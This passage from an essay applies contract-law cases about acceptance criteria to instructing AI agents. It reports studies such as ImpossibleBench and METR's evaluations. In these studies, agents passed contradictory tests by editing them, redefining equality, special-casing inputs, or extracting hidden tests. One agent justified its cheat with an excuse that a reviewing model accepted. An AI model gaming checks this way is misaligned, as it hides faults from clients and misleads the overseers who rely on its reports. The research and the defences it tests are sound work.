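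CIS could have protected itself by adding an entry to the table that made the launch of home insurance a condition of AG5, though IBM might have charged more in return for waiting to be paid. A drafter should attach criteria to every milestone, or label a payment plainly as an instalment due on a set date. If the council pays for a map licence in three parts and calls the last one "Stage 3", an official may later assume that the council can withhold the money until the booking page works.

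### Why IBM could not walk away

IBM sent its invoice on 24 March 2017. One of its staff described it internally as "more a leverage tool". Three days later CIS's accounts department rejected the invoice because it had no purchase order number. IBM could not supply the number because CIS had deliberately withheld it. On 27 July IBM terminated the contract for non-payment, saying that CIS evidently expected IBM to finish the project without further payment.

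The contract allowed CIS to withhold payment if it disputed an invoice in good faith and gave notice within seven business days. IBM argued that asking for a missing number did not amount to disputing the invoice. O'Farrell disagreed because the email had refused the invoice outright and IBM's own records listed the invoice as disputed. CIS had misread the contract, but its reading was arguable, so it had acted in good faith. CIS owed the £2.9 million but could withhold it until the two sides had settled the dispute. IBM therefore had no right to terminate, and it committed a serious breach by leaving. The Court of Appeal agreed, according to the law firm Fenwick Elliott's summary, *Soteria Insurance Ltd v IBM United Kingdom Ltd*, which uses CIS's later name.

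By then the project had cost more than £120 million and left a system "offering little or no value". CIS claimed £128 million for wasted spending. The contract barred claims for lost profit, revenue or savings. O'Farrell held that this also barred the claim for wasted spending, because CIS would have recovered that spending from the profits and savings of a working system. She awarded damages only for IBM's delays.

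In April 2022 the Court of Appeal reversed this part of the decision. The lawyer Radcliffe explains in *Resolving Exclusion Confusion* that the judges held wasted spending and lost profit to be different claims, even though a client might hope to recover its spending from its profits. The award rose from about £13 million to about £80.5 million before interest and costs, according to Addleshaw Goddard, CIS's solicitors. A cap on IBM's liability kept the award below the sum claimed.

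CIS recovered much of what it had lost on the failed system, but only because IBM wrongly terminated the contract and one exclusion clause did not mention "wasted expenditure"; the milestone's purpose did not help its case.

### Indiana's welfare contract

In December 2006 Indiana hired IBM for ten years and $1.3 billion to repair what its governor called "America's worst welfare system". People would apply online or by telephone instead of meeting a caseworker. Writing for Indiana's Supreme Court in *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation*, David (2016) explains that the contract described success in two ways. It set measures, such as how promptly IBM processed applications, and the sums IBM would pay for missing them. It also listed policy objectives, including "efficient, accurate and timely" decisions on who qualified for help. Under one clause, the two sides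 had to read any unclear term in line with the objectives, but the objectives could not expand IBM's duties.

IBM brought the new system to 59 of the state's 92 counties. Applicants waited too long for decisions, and the federal government passed on complaints that people had wrongly lost their benefits. In March 2009 the state sent IBM a list of 36 problems. IBM replied that many were unrelated to any measure in the contract, but agreed to work on them. That October the state gave notice that it was ending the contract, and they later sued each other.

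The state could end the contract for cause only if IBM had committed a material breach, meaning one serious enough to release the other side from the deal. Three courts gave three different answers to the question of what makes a breach material:

| Court | Material breach? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trial court, 2012 | No | IBM had missed timeliness measures but paid the agreed sums, and the state had gained a great deal, including less fraud and lower costs |
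| Court of Appeals, 2014 | Yes | The policy objectives were the heart of the contract, and IBM had failed to achieve them |
| Supreme Court, 2016 | Yes | The contract set its own test, and IBM's many failures met it when taken together |

The two lower courts had relied on a general test from the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American law. The test weighs how much of the expected benefit the injured side loses, whether money can make up for the loss, what the side in breach would forfeit, how likely that side is to fix the breach, and whether it acted in good faith. David held that this test applies only when a contract does not set its own. Indiana's contract did set one, which required a breach, or a series of smaller breaches, to be "material considering this Agreement as a whole".

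IBM was right that the policy objectives created no duties by themselves, and David thought the Court of Appeals had probably relied on them too heavily. But they still counted, because one of the contract's eight standards for judging IBM's performance was the company's efforts to help the state achieve them.

Another standard was the state's satisfaction. David took this to mean whether a reasonable client would have been satisfied, and IBM's executives had admitted in evidence that the state had reason to be dissatisfied. Paying the agreed sums did not excuse the missed measures, because the contract expressly kept the state's right to terminate. IBM also could not blame the recession or the 2008 floods, because it had never used the contract's procedures for raising them.

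The case is an imperfect example of work that met the wording but not the purpose, because IBM had repeatedly missed its timeliness measures. The court therefore did not have to decide what would happen to a contractor that met every measure and still failed the people applying for help. The trial court's view that a contractor can make up for a missed measure by paying money lost because of this contract's wording, and it might succeed under another contract.

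In *International Business Machines Corporation v. State of Indiana* (David, 2019), the Indiana Supreme Court upheld damages of $128 million, reduced to $78.2 million after deducting what the state owed IBM. Nearly all of the damages were for a replacement system that brought back local offices and face-to-face meetings. Justice Geoffrey Slaughter dissented on this point, arguing that IBM had agreed to build the remote system and the state was charging it for a different and more expensive one. He would have limited those costs to $3 million, and he predicted that suppliers would now raise their prices for the state or refuse its work. This is a drawback of judging work by its purpose, because the client can change its mind about how to achieve that purpose after the contractor has set its price.

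A drafter should therefore state the purpose in the contract and say how it will be used. The objective in the council's statement of work would help settle the meaning of unclear terms. If the council wants to reject a page for failing this objective, it must also list the objective among the acceptance criteria.

### The wrong brand of pipe

In *Jacob & Youngs v. Kent*, which New York's highest court decided in 1921, the contractor's work met the purpose of the specification but not its wording. The firm had built a country house for about $77,000. The specification called for wrought-iron pipe made in Reading, Pennsylvania, but much of the pipe came from other manufacturers. Kent, the owner, had already moved in when his architect ordered the firm to replace it, and most of the pipe was inside finished walls. The firm refused, and Kent withheld the last $3,483.46.

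Nobody had planned the substitution. According to the dissenting opinion, the builder's superintendent checked the first delivery, about 1,000 feet, and found that it was Reading pipe, but nobody checked the later deliveries. The brands differed only in the name stamped on the metal every six or seven feet, and the builder offered to prove that the other pipe was equal in quality and price.

The court ruled for the firm by four votes to three. Judge Benjamin Cardozo applied the doctrine of substantial performance, under which a contractor whose only deviations are trivial and innocent can collect the price, less the loss they cause. He measured that loss by the drop in the house's value, which was little or nothing, rather than the cost of tearing out the walls. A contractor who had cheated could not have relied on this rule. The dissenters replied that Kent had paid for Reading pipe and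 was entitled to it, whatever his reasons.

Cardozo added that an owner can make exact performance a condition of payment by using clear enough words, but general words are not enough. The contract required the firm to replace any work that did not match the specification, and Kent asked the court to reconsider because of this clause. The court refused, holding that when a defect is trivial, breaking the promise to replace the work also leads only to damages.

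A drafter who cares about a deviation should therefore name it and say what will happen if it occurs. The council might write that the booking page must take addresses from the council's register, and that the council will reject a page that uses any other source. For the maps on the page, writing "or equivalent" would be enough.

### Why decided cases are unusual

These cases are not a fair sample of failed projects. The law firm Linklaters notes in its commentary on the CIS case that failed IT projects are common, but clients and contractors rarely take them all the way to court because litigation is expensive and the result uncertain. The legal scholars George Priest and Benjamin Klein explained in 1984 that when both sides can predict the result, they save money by settling, so the disputes that reach judgment tend to be close ones.

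A project with a clear contract can fail just as badly without producing a court judgment, so the three cases can't show how often missing criteria cause failures, or how often clients who wrote good criteria lost their money anyway. They can only show how a missing criterion hurt a particular client. Two of the three involve IBM, which probably reflects the size of its contracts more than the quality of its work.

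### Trying the lessons on agents

The lesson about milestones also applies well to agents. An agent on a long job often works through a list of tasks, marking each one complete. If a task is called "prepare the addresses" and has no criterion, the agent can mark it complete whatever state the addresses are in. The sales manager has no milestone payment to withhold, but she can keep the agent from starting each task until the previous one is done. A script might block work on the mailing file until every eligible customer has a complete address.

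Purpose is harder to judge, because the contract cases relied on a judge to decide it. O'Farrell heard 20 witnesses and five experts and gave her judgment more than three years after IBM left the project. Indiana waited almost ten years for its final figure. The manager has only an afternoon, with a printer waiting, and no opposing lawyer to point out what she has missed. She could ask a colleague who did not write the instructions to argue for rejecting the file, which would at least give her one side of the argument a court would hear.

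Courts also have time to learn the background. O'Farrell interpreted the milestone table based on what both sides knew in 2015, and used their emails to decide what "Application Gate" meant. If the manager forgets to mention the spreadsheet of refusals, the agent will have no later hearing in which to learn about it.

Stating the purpose helps only if the agent gives it weight. A contractor knows that a court may apply a purpose clause and can also imply terms the contract leaves out. An agent has no reason to fear a court, so the clause's effect depends on how the developer trained the agent and how the instructions rank the purpose against everything else. Indiana's contract has a useful rule that unclear instructions should be read in the way that serves the purpose. For an agent, the manager should add that it must stop and ask when a clear instruction would defeat the purpose.

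She can test whether the agent follows this rule before she relies on it. She could give it the six customers from the earlier example, state the purpose (one catalogue for each eligible household), and keep the bad criterion that no email address may appear twice. Tom and Ruth Hale live apart but share an email address. If the agent drops Ruth without comment, stating the purpose has not stopped it from applying the bad criterion. Agents vary from run to run, so she should repeat the test several times. Even then, a good result on six customers would be weak evidence of how the agent would handle a file of thousands.

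The lesson about deviations changes more, because Cardozo wanted to spare a builder the ruinous cost of opening finished walls just to change the brand of pipe. If the council asks for one software library and the agent uses an equivalent, another run can easily replace it, so the council can insist on its exact wording without doing much harm. This is no longer true once other work depends on the substitute. If the page has already stored thousands of bookings in the wrong format, changing the format is as hard as replacing Kent's pipes.

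The council should therefore require the agent to list every substitution in its report, and should check that list against the files in every delivery, not just the first. The council should also specify where an equivalent is acceptable. Otherwise it may reject a sound page over an unimportant detail, and then have to check the whole of the next version.

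## Gaps in the specification and agents that follow the wording

The council can name acceptable substitutes for one software library, but it cannot list everything an agent might replace. Every contract is incomplete in this way. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a seemingly complete agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The agreement does not state that the buyer won't pay for rotten peas, or that neither side expects a delivery if a hurricane destroys the crop.

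### How people fill the gaps

People sign such contracts anyway because law and custom supply much of what the wording leaves out:

- **Implied terms:** a court adds a term that both sides took for granted. In 1939 the English judge Frank MacKinnon imagined a bystander suggesting the missing term during the negotiations. If both sides would have answered "Oh, of course!", the term belongs in the contract. The council need not write that the booking page must not show residents each other's addresses.
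- **Trade usage:** words have the meaning that people in the trade regularly give them. An American builder who orders a two-by-four expects timber that measures 1½ by 3½ inches.
- **Past dealings:** if the contractor supplied a staff guide with each of its last three projects, the council can argue that the price of the fourth includes one.
- **Good faith:** in American law, neither side may exploit a gap to deprive the other of what it bargained for. English courts are more reluctant to impose such a duty.
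- **Renegotiation:** the two sides agree on a new term when something unexpected happens.

In *Frigaliment Importing Co. v. B.N.S. International Sales Corp.* (1960), a federal judge in New York, Henry Friendly, looked well beyond the wording of the contracts to decide what "chicken" meant. Frigaliment, a Swiss company, had ordered frozen chicken from BNS in New York. The contracts specified the grade, the packing and two sizes of bird, but the larger birds were old hens, fit only for stewing. Frigaliment had expected young birds for broiling and frying, so it sued.

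Dictionaries supported both meanings, so Friendly considered other evidence:

- **The negotiations:** the two companies' cables were mainly in German but used the English word "chicken". Frigaliment claimed to have chosen the word because the German *Huhn* includes stewing hens. But a BNS officer testified that he had asked Frigaliment's representative what kind of chicken it wanted, and that the answer was "any kind".
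- **The trade:** Frigaliment's witnesses said that "chicken" meant a young bird. One of them, however, wrote "broiler" in his own contracts when he wanted young birds. BNS was also new to the poultry business, so Frigaliment needed especially strong proof of a trade meaning.
- **Government rules:** the contracts called for government-inspected, Grade A birds, and the Department of Agriculture's regulations listed stewing hens as a class of chicken.
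- **The price:** Frigaliment was paying 33 cents a pound for the larger birds when young ones of that size cost 35 to 37 cents. It could hardly have expected BNS to sell at a loss.

Friendly dismissed the claim because Frigaliment had to prove the narrower meaning and had not done so. The company could have avoided the dispute by writing "broilers".

An agent can use some of the same evidence. It has learned many trade meanings from its training text, and it can read any files the client provides. It usually knows nothing about past dealings unless the client supplies a record of them, so the sales manager might include last spring's mailing file and a note of what went wrong with it. The agent can also ask, as the BNS officer said he did.

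### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a contract with a reward function, which scores an AI system's actions during training. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, expecting it to race. Instead, the system scored highly by circling round the targets without finishing. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that errors like this are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", because designers face nearly all the problems that make contracts incomplete.

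| Reason | In a contract | In a reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody thinks of everything | The peas agreement ignores hurricanes | The designers overlook a side effect |
| Thinking and drafting take effort | The two sides leave out unlikely events | The designers decide not to deal with every case |
| Enforcement is expensive | The two sides omit a term that would need costly evidence | Engineers cannot successfully train a system on the reward they would like |
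| Some things are impossible to describe or verify | A court cannot tell whether a condition was met | No known technique can teach the system the right goal |
| The sides expect to know more later | They plan to renegotiate | The designers plan to revise the reward |
| Somebody else can decide later | A judge fills the gap if there is a dispute | A third party completes the reward |
| One side gains from silence | A seller does not mention a risk that would weaken its position | A designer hides information from the system so that it learns better |

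The last row is the weakest match, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recognise, because designers do not bargain with a machine over its reward. Economists give two more strategic reasons for gaps in contracts, and these are equally hard to apply to AI agents. The two sides may agree not to investigate every risk, because each would spend money looking for an advantage over the other. They may also leave one term vague to keep some influence over behaviour that no contract can control.

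Their main argument is about what happens after a gap appears. Suppose a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room, and one day there is a vase in its path. The reward doesn't cover vases, so the robot knocks it over. A person paid by the box would walk round the vase, even though her contract doesn't cover vases either, because she knows she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed.

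Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will also need to draw on norms from outside their instructions. A fixed list of norms would not be enough, because the right action depends on the circumstances. If the boxes contain medical equipment for injured people, nobody will care about the vase, unless it is sacred to those people. A system would have to predict which actions a community would condemn and count that condemnation against them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield offer this as a conjecture and a research programme, without experiments.

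Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, extend the argument to language models. Gillian Hadfield is an author of both papers. They define a contract as a pair (a, r), in which a is the model's action and r(x, y) is the reward for giving response y to prompt x. A complete contract would need the right reward for every possible prompt and response. Developers instead estimate r by asking people to choose between pairs of responses. A common method assumes that the probability of someone preferring y₁ to y₂ is

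exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

If response y₁ has a reward one point higher than response y₂, people should choose y₁ about 73% of the time. But people can judge only a tiny fraction of possible responses, so the reward for the rest is an extrapolation. The reward can also reflect the wrong quality. If long answers tend to earn higher rewards, the model may learn to write at length without being more helpful.

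Stanczak and colleagues seek remedies in social norms, economics and law, and want more of the people affected to help set a model's objectives. For example, a model that knew local norms would not recommend a bar to someone in a place where alcohol is forbidden. Stanczak and colleagues deliberately leave out the technical details, which makes their proposal hard to test. Their comparison with a contract also fits poorly in places. They describe a model as implicitly accepting or rejecting its contract, but unlike a contractor, a model cannot propose different terms.

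Failures like the robot breaking the vase are less worrying now that models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which covers most ordinary norms but not the practices of a particular mail-order company. A client who prompts an agent relies on two incomplete specifications, the developer's reward and the client's own prompt, and can improve only the prompt.

### Three ways to miss the purpose

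People often complain that AI agents take instructions too literally. The complaint covers three different behaviours, and only one of them is literal reading.

| Behaviour | With the catalogue mailing | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Literal reading:** the agent follows the words against their evident purpose | The manager wants one catalogue per household but adds that no email address may appear twice. The agent drops Ruth Hale, who shares an address with Tom. | Correct the wording, state the purpose, and tell the agent to ask if they conflict |
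| **Guessing:** the agent fills a gap with something plausible | Nobody mentions the refusals spreadsheet. The agent assumes that an empty "no post" box means the customer has not objected. | Supply the missing fact, or have the agent list its assumptions before it starts |
| **Cheating:** the agent satisfies the test instead of the words | A script rejects the file because two rows have the same address. The agent adds a full stop to one of them. | Forbid it, protect the script, use held-out tests, and give the agent a way to report a problem |

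Literal reading and cheating are both specification gaming, but an agent that drops Ruth Hale has obeyed an instruction, while one that adds a full stop has disobeyed the instruction to remove duplicates, so clearer wording about duplicates might not stop it. A wrong guess is not gaming, because the agent may be trying to serve the purpose of the task with too little information, like someone acting on a false domain assumption.

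### Evidence of literal reading

Most of the evidence on literal reading comes from developers' advice to customers. According to Anthropic's 2025 prompting guide for its Claude 4 models, the company trained them to follow instructions more precisely than earlier models, so customers who liked older models going "above and beyond" may have to ask for it. Anthropic's 2026 guide, which also covers Claude Fable 5, repeats this advice and compares Claude to a brilliant new employee who does not know the company's norms. The guidance for Claude Opus 4.8 covers literal instruction following as a separate topic.

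According to the newsletter The Product Compass, OpenAI updated its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, in December 2025. Under the new text, models should consider "the underlying intent" as well as the literal wording. In the newsletter's view, the two companies are converging from opposite directions.

Such guidance shows what developers want from their models, not what the models do. Leaving out features nobody requested also differs from defeating an obvious purpose. A client who has carefully written exclusions into a statement of work may prefer a model that does only what it was asked. Anthropic's 2025 guide recommends explaining why an instruction matters, which gives the model something like the objectives in Indiana's contract with IBM.

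### Evidence of guessing

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured guessing more directly. It collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three jobs: explaining code, advising travellers and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated only 10 of a job's requirements, but scripts or a language model checked the output against all 20. The language model's judgements agreed with people's 95.6% of the time.

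In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They did best on conventions about format, such as beginning with a summary, where the share was 70.7%. The share was 22.9% for requirements that applied only under some condition, such as warning travellers about bad weather.

The guesses were also unstable. When a requirement was unstated, success varied more than twice as much from one prompt to another. After model updates, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost double the rate for stated ones. When OpenAI replaced the May 2024 version of GPT-4o with the August version, the model became 48% less likely to produce text that readers could skim. A client who relied on skimmable text would have received it less often, even with the same prompt.

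The three models in the main comparison date from 2024 and early 2025. o3-mini, a reasoning model, guessed about a fifth more requirements than the smaller Llama 3.3, so today's models probably guess even more. But a model can't guess unusual requirements, which include some of the manager's most important ones.

Models may hedge, refuse or ask for clarification instead of guessing when they meet a gap, according to research cited in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025). Asking is usually best for the client, provided the agent notices that something is missing.

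### Tests that contradict the specification

To measure cheating, researchers need tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) created such tasks by altering the tests in two existing collections of programming tasks. LiveCodeBench has short, self-contained problems, and SWE-bench has repairs to real software spread over many files.

A "one-off" task changed one expected answer. For example, a correct program for counting certain numbers between 10 and 20 returns 2, but the altered test requires 3. A "conflicting" task added a copy of a test with a different answer, so the same input had to produce two results. The agent was instructed not to change the tests, and to stop if it found one that contradicted the specification. Any agent that passed had therefore broken the specification.

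GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. The agents used four methods:

- They edited the tests, despite the instruction not to.
- They changed what "equal" meant. GPT-5 once wrote an error code that counted as equal to any piece of text, so two contradictory tests both passed.
- They kept a count of how often the test had called the program, and gave a different answer each time.
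- They wrote a special case that recognised the test's input and returned the expected answer.

These results are evidence against the idea that agents simply follow the wording, because an agent that read its instructions literally would have stopped. One Claude model justified its code as "backward compatibility" (keeping an old feature working), although the task was to stop relying on that feature. A reviewing model accepted this excuse. Reviewing models caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench.

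The tasks are artificial, because most clients do not write tests that nobody can honestly pass, but a client can write one by mistake. If the manager's script treats all the flats in a building as one household, it will reject every correct mailing file, and an agent that alters the file to pass will hide the mistake from her.

### Results for newer models

More recent models still cheat, but the rates vary widely. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) ran three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models on the altered LiveCodeBench tasks.

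| Model | One-off tasks passed by cheating | Conflicting tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 90 (43%) | None |
| Opus 5.5 | 5 of 90 (5.6%) | None |
| Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 60 (3.3%) | None |

Opus, the strongest of the three, cheated far less than Sonnet, so cheating did not simply rise with ability. These figures are not directly comparable with GPT-5's 2.9%, because Ghosh used a different set-up and allowed the agents to change the tests. The small tasks and the single developer also limit how far the results apply.

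In June 2026, METR had trouble measuring the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited faults in the test environment or used methods that the task disallowed. In one case, the model exposed the hidden tests by hiding code in its trial submissions. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

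The result depended on how METR scored these attempts:

- As failures, which is METR's normal practice, they gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours.
- When METR discarded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.
- As successes, they gave more than 270 hours.

METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement, and adds that the prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, but METR states that this did not change its conclusions. A client has to make a similar decision about which methods are acceptable.

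*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,810 passing runs for cheating. A violation was counted only if there was evidence that the agent had knowingly used a shortcut that affected, or was meant to affect, its score. The table gives the share of passed tasks on SWE-Bench Pro, another collection of software tasks, that had at least one violation.

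| Developer | Earlier model | Mid-2026 model | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

The later models improved sharply, though the conditions were not identical. Luo and colleagues compared Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on the same 36 tasks and found rates of 67% and 11%. A fall like this does not prove that the problem is solved. METR warned that if future models misbehaved much less, the reason might be that they had learned to avoid detection.

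The high rates also exaggerate the danger to an ordinary client. Agents often cheated by finding the finished solution in the project's history, but the council's project history cannot contain a booking page that nobody has built yet. *OWE-Bench* (2026) set 14 models long engineering tasks and gave deliberate cheating a score of zero. This rule changed the result of only eight trials out of 2,912, though other trials that involved cheating had scored zero anyway. Successful cheating may therefore be rare when the task is possible and the agent cannot find a finished solution.

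### Order of precedence

The documents in a contract often contradict each other, as the drawing and the calculations did in the *Balfour Beatty* case. An order-of-precedence clause sets which document prevails. In a standard clause for US federal building contracts, the specifications prevail over the drawings. If either contains a discrepancy, the contractor must report it promptly and wait for a written decision. A contractor who makes an adjustment without one bears the risk and expense.

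The Uniform Commercial Code ranks gap-fillers similarly. Express terms come first, then how the two sides have behaved under the contract so far, their past dealings, and trade usage, in that order. Custom can explain the wording but does not override it.

A client could give an agent a rule of this kind, such as "the specification takes precedence over the tests". Zhong and colleagues tried four wordings on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. All four forbade changes to the tests:

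1. The loosest told the model to follow the specification and pass all the tests, which was impossible.
2. The next dropped the order to pass the tests.
3. A stricter one asked the model to point out flawed tests, and added that a correct program mattered more than passing them.
4. The strictest told the model to stop if it found a flawed test, explain the flaw, and not shape the code to pass.

GPT-5 and o3 both cheated on more than 85% of tasks under each of the two loosest wordings, so removing the order to pass the tests was evidently not enough to prevent cheating. Under the strictest wording, the rate was 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. The wordings differ in several ways, so the effect of ranking the specification above the tests cannot be isolated.

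On the larger SWE-bench tasks, stricter wording helped much less. GPT-5's rate fell from 66% to 54%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. This may be partly because the instructions told the agent to stop, but the software around it reported each failure and prompted it to try again. When Zhong and colleagues let the agent end the job by flagging it for a person, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Opus 4.1 improved much less.

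Ghosh's experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of a single rule. Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 22 of 60 one-off tasks without the rule, and on one of the same 60 after Ghosh added "Do not special-case tests to make them pass." It still did honest work, passing 28 of 30 unaltered tasks compared with 29 before. The rule forbids one method of cheating and doesn't explicitly rank the specification above the tests, but it has that effect. However, adding "This session is recorded", which isn't a rule, also cut the number of tasks it cheated on from 22 to six. Some of the improvement may therefore come from reminding the agent that the client cares how it does the work.

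A written rule takes little effort to add and is clearly worth including, but it did not work reliably for every model or task. Technical limits can support it. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating almost disappeared, but the agents also did worse on honest tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided most of that drop in performance and stopped the agents from editing the tests, though they could still write special cases for them.

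The sales manager could rank her instructions in the same way. The highest priority would be to leave out people who have refused post, followed by sending only one catalogue per household, then making the list complete. Passing the checking script would be the lowest priority. She should add that if the script rejects a file that follows the other rules, the agent must stop and report that the script rejected it. The software must also give the agent a way to stop.

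### Whether capable models need long specifications

If models become good enough at inferring what people want, clients may not need to write so much. Some evidence supports this. Yang and colleagues found that when requirements from developers' existing prompts were left out, the models still met 65.2% of them. In an experiment on software repairs, Smékal found no credible loss of success when a bare statement of the goal replaced a full specification.

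Long specifications can make models less likely to meet each requirement. When Yang and colleagues stated requirements one at a time, models met them 98.7% of the time. With 19 in the same prompt, GPT-4o's figure fell to 85.0% and Llama 3.3's to 79.7%. Some requirements conflicted, but the models also missed others that did not. Software that chose which requirements to state, and left out those that Llama 3.3 met without being told, raised compliance by 3.8% on average and shortened prompts by more than 40%.

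A long list might also encourage literal reading. Courts sometimes infer that a contract listing several things deliberately excludes the rest. If the council names five web browsers that the booking page must support, a judge might conclude that it did not care about a sixth. A model trained to follow instructions precisely could draw the same conclusion. This is plausible, but Yang and colleagues did not test it. They measured how often models neglected stated requirements.

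A model cannot infer facts it has no access to, such as the refusals in a colleague's spreadsheet, however good it is at inferring intentions. Better inference would not necessarily prevent cheating either. Agents cheated in *ImpossibleBench* even though they had been told what to do if the tests contradicted the specification, so they did not have to infer that the specification mattered more.

The manager can therefore leave out ordinary formatting details and focus her instructions on the purpose, the firm limits and anything specific to her company. She should still check the details she left out, especially after the provider updates the model. Leaving them out conflicts slightly with the advice to show the agent every acceptance criterion, but not for a mailing with only a handful of criteria. With twenty, she could split the job, having the agent first choose who receives a catalogue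 and then, in a separate run, lay out the file for the printer.

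## Acceptance when work arrives faster than it can be checked

If the sales manager splits her mailing into two runs, she has to check two results instead of one, which is manageable for a single mailing. But a client that keeps agents working all day can receive more work than its staff can read, and acceptance procedures written for contractors don't cover this case.

### What contracts assume about pace

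Suppose the town council has agents maintaining the booking page and its other online services, and they deliver 300 changes a day. If an official needs 15 minutes to check each change properly, checking a day's work takes 75 hours, which would occupy ten people full time. The table shows how that pace affects some ordinary contract terms.

| Term | What it assumes | At 300 changes a day |
|---|---|---|
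| The client has ten working days to inspect | Deliveries are few and far apart | 3,000 changes arrive before the first decision is due, and later ones build on earlier ones |
| The client may send witnesses to the tests | Tests happen on an agreed date | Tests finish in seconds, day and night |
| Somebody rates the severity of each fault | There is time to discuss each one | If one change in ten has a fault, officials must rate 30 a day |
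| The contractor pays for a retest | Failure costs enough to discourage careless submissions | A new attempt costs the client a little money and the agent nothing |
| Deemed acceptance | The client had a fair chance to look | Most changes take effect unread |

The retest rule matters most because a contractor that fails a test may lose weeks of unpaid work, which gives it a reason to submit only what it expects to pass. A standard clause in US federal supply contracts adds to this by letting the government charge the contractor for a repeat inspection and requiring the contractor to disclose any earlier rejection when it resubmits goods. An AI agent loses nothing by failing a test, and its final report may describe only the attempt that passed.

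### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request asks colleagues to review a patch and merge it into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

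| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level among the 564 developers with at least three active months. AI probably did not cause the whole increase. When He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output and with coworkers in the same month, their main estimate was 1.46 times.

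The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. Multiplying the share of pull requests without human review by the total volume shows that about nine times as many got no human review.

Quality did not collapse in the data from He et al., who describe the merge rate as essentially flat. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers would probably have reversed more of the agents' code if it had kept breaking. Developers also did not make disproportionately many bug fixes after AI-written changes.

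But these measures are weak evidence that the company was still checking enough. The merge rate depends on how strict the reviewers are, and late in the study the company began approving some changes automatically. A change is reversed only if somebody notices a fault, and fewer people were looking for faults. A security hole or code that nobody can maintain may not cause trouble for years. Bug fixes per developer also rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, while pull requests overall rose to 1.8 times theirs. He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

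Careful review was still slower in 2026 than before the rise in volume. The slowest tenth of pull requests with written human comments originally took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold rose to 114 hours at the peak and was still about 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered because it sent a smaller share of its work through careful review.

Human review is also patchy in open-source projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell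 from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. A few prolific contributors may therefore account for much of the unreviewed work.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by a person working with AI were closed without explicit review. Those from people with little stake in the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. A client would normally want a stranger's work checked more closely, since a stranger is more likely to misunderstand the project.

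### Acceptance sampling

Factories had to accept more work than they could check long before software companies did. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed inspection tables at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the late 1920s and early 1930s. During the Second World War, the US military needed a way to buy munitions without inspecting every item, according to *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter. Some tests also destroy the item, so testing every shell that way would leave none to use.

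The solution was acceptance sampling, in which the client inspects a random sample from a batch, called a lot, to decide whether to accept the whole lot. A single sampling plan needs only two numbers, n and c, according to *How do you Choose a Single Sampling Plan?* from NIST, the US standards institute. The client inspects n items and accepts the lot if at most c are defective. Otherwise, the client rejects it.

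If each item has a probability p of being defective, the chance of accepting the lot is

P(accept) = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from 0 to c

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. Each term is the probability of finding exactly i defective items. With n = 80 and c = 2, the client adds the probabilities of finding none, one and two:

| Defective items in the sample | Lot with 1% defects | Lot with 5% defects |
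|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 2% |
| 1 | 36% | 7% |
| 2 | 14% | 14% |
| **Chance of acceptance** | **95%** | **23%** |

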